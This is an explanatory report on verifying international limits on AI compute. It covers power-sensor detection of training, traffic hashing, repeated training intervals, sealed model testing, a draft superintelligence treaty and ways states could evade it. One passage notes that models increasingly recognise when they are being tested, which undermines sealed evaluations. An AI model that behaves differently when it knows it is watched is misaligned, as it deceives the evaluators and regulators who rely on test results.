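Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether its chips are training a model or serving one to users. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried to determine this from electrical measurements alone. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training stands out mainly when the chip updates the weights, which never happens during serving.

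In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also used a single H200 but trained the detector only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In continuous use, it caught all 188 training episodes mixed in with permitted work, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Both studies included attempts to disguise training, and the detectors caught most of them.

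A frontier data centre has many thousands of chips. If 10,000 of them each had a probe and produced one alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 1,100 alarms an hour. They could perhaps respond only when many chips produced alarms together, since a large training run uses thousands at once. The alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Kimpson's test model had only 168 million parameters, and neither experiment covered a run spread over many chips.

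In principle, a probe shows inspectors only whether the chip is training, but the raw recording may contain much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the design of models and even their weights. A state would therefore want the sensor to report only its result and keep the recording sealed. The detector's accuracy hardly changed when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold. This suggests that inspectors could use a coarser sensor, which would presumably expose less.

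Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording the data that enters and leaves a data centre. Devices on every outside cable compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal it. The auditor receives the codes and can later pick some of them and demand the original data, which goes to a secure facility for checks. If the operator hands over different data, the codes will not match. The state exposes a sample of its traffic to the facility, and the rest stays private. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

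Chips could also keep records of their own work. Baker and colleagues think this approach would ultimately leave the smallest margin of error, but it requires every party to trust the chip's supplier, and owners might have to replace chips with weak security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes counters that tally a chip's operations as the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals.

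### Confirming a declared training run

An operator that declares a training run may still misstate its size or purpose. Inspectors can check the declaration by repeating part of the run. The operator saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data used in between. The inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the computation from the saved weights and check whether the result matches the next saved version. They also compare the declared total of computing with sensor records to make sure nothing is missing.

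Suppose a laboratory declares a run of 10²⁶ operations in 1,000 intervals, and the inspectors repeat 20 of them. If a tenth of the intervals are false, the chance that all 20 are genuine is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the inspectors would catch the false declaration 88% of the time. Repeating those 20 intervals, or 2% of the run, would occupy about 2,000 H100s for a month at the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier.

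Checking a developer's work by repeating it means putting code, data and intermediate weights, nearly everything the developer guards, into the machine that does the check. Baker and colleagues therefore propose small "trusted clusters" that both sides can physically secure. The only information that needs to leave the cluster is whether the results match. In 2025 they listed building these clusters as an open task, along with finding better ways to check the code and data that operators submit. A rival's engineers would probably have to help design and guard a building that held the other country's most valuable models, and the two governments would need to agree where to put it.

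### Testing weights under seal

A trusted cluster could also test a finished model. The developer loads the weights, and the cluster runs a test both parties have agreed on, such as one measuring how much the model helps with biological weapons, and releases only the score. A hash can link the tested file to the final version from the declared training run, so the developer cannot submit a weaker model instead.

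Testing a sealed model would let a state prove something about it without letting anyone copy it, but the proof is weaker than it looks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that researchers cannot currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous skill more reliably than they can show that the model lacks one. Sealing one file also provides no information about other copies. Baker and colleagues add that even a perfectly verified score is useful only if the rule behind it addresses the danger the parties were worried about.

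The same approach could protect research. Scher proposes that an AI system read a laboratory's code and report only findings that matter for the agreement, such as a new training algorithm. Inspectors would never see the code. But each government would have to trust the reviewing system, which could be badly built or tricked.

### A draft treaty with numbers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) shows what a binding control might require. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks, as a threat to human survival. Their draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence.

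| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training below these limits | Above 10²² operations | Advance report and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Holding connected or co-located chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only at declared, monitored sites |

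The ban on new models starts at a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would have exceeded the ban's limit. The draft ties the chip limit to the training limits. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Each party would have 120 days to move all larger clusters to declared sites and submit a register of them, which it would update every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before transferring AI chips and could not destroy any without supervision. Private owners could keep their data centres. At the sites, a technical body could combine inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeated workloads. If these could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

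The rules on research go beyond anything in earlier arms control. Parties would restrict the design of better AI chips and work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors inside selected organisations. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

The draft by Scher and colleagues relies little on inspection without disclosure. A developer that wants to train a model using more than 10²² operations must give the technical body supervised access to all its code and data, and hand over saved versions of the model on request. Inspectors may not carry storage devices out of the building. Scher and colleagues accept that verification risks leaking sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead. They consider superintelligence worse than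 either, but acknowledged in 2025 that governments did not yet share their view.

Article VII keeps military data centres under verification but allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. The commentary acknowledges that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. Automated monitoring is also the least mature part of the verification system. If it failed to give enough assurance, the rule on switching chips off would apply to military data centres too. However, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could presumably protect its own sites. Other members would have a veto only if they joined the council. Of the six treatments, the draft applies control to military compute, but it gives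 the two strongest parties something close to an affirmed right.

### What could defeat it

Hidden data centres are the most serious problem. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them. Far fewer chips could break the draft's rules. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month, and a site of that size is too small for the satellite classifier to find. A higher limit would be easier to police, because a violator would need a larger site or much more time.

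The people working on a secret AI project may be easier to find than its buildings. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, and rates whistleblowers and intelligence as the best tools against secret projects. One model is the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Such programmes could start soon and would reveal few technical secrets, but a government may regard a citizen who reports to a foreign body as a spy. There will also be fewer potential informants if AI systems take over most of the research.

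Any fixed compute limit weakens as training comes to need less compute. Even if the compute needed falls only threefold each year, the lowest rate Barnett cites, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop below one within three years to offer the same protection. Inspectors would then be looking for single chips. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training, but that research itself needs little compute. According to a study Scher cites, about half of the innovations behind two leading models took less than eight H100-equivalents to develop, which is half of what the draft lets anyone hold without monitoring.

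A government may also fear that monitoring equipment has hidden functions that serve its rival. Most advanced chips are American designs, so China would have reason to distrust a security feature inside them. The fear is stronger if the feature can also disable the chip, as some versions in the draft could. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve disabling a chip. Cankaya and colleagues propose a design with no processor that both sides must trust. It uses passive optical splitters, simple parts that copy the light in a cable, so that each side can process its own copy. This addresses the worry about hidden functions, but the state still has to let the equipment into the building.

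Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them open-weight. Because nobody can recall published weights, their draft treaty lets people keep using these models and limits only further training. That compromise was easier to accept in 2025 than it is now, because companies have since published stronger models, including Kimi K3. A treaty signed later would have to allow the use of whatever models were already available.

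### How much states could keep hidden

Technology could greatly reduce what states have to reveal to have their compute verified. A location check can reveal only which country a chip is in. Distinguishing training from serving requires an on-site sensor, but perhaps not access to code or weights. These methods would suit the commercial data centres that hold most known compute. They would help less at a military site whose existence is secret, because inspectors can't count the chips in a building until the government declares it.

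Sealed tests could let inspectors check a declared model without revealing its weights. Other copies may exist, so a limit on weights would still depend on limiting training.

Inspection without disclosure helps least with military AI, because a probe that detects training cannot reveal what the model is for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that it may be too early for formal limits and points to confidence-building measures, in which states reduce risk by being more open with each other. For example, states could explain how they test military systems without handing over the systems.

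Satellites, interviews and on-site inspectors have been used to verify earlier treaties. Most of the hardware methods are still designs or laboratory prototypes, and no pair of rival states has tried them on each other's data centres. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes, perhaps between national AI safety institutes. A pilot between allies could measure costs and false alarms at realistic scale, but it could not show whether Chinese officials would accept a sealed box built with American help, or whether American officials would accept one built with Chinese help.
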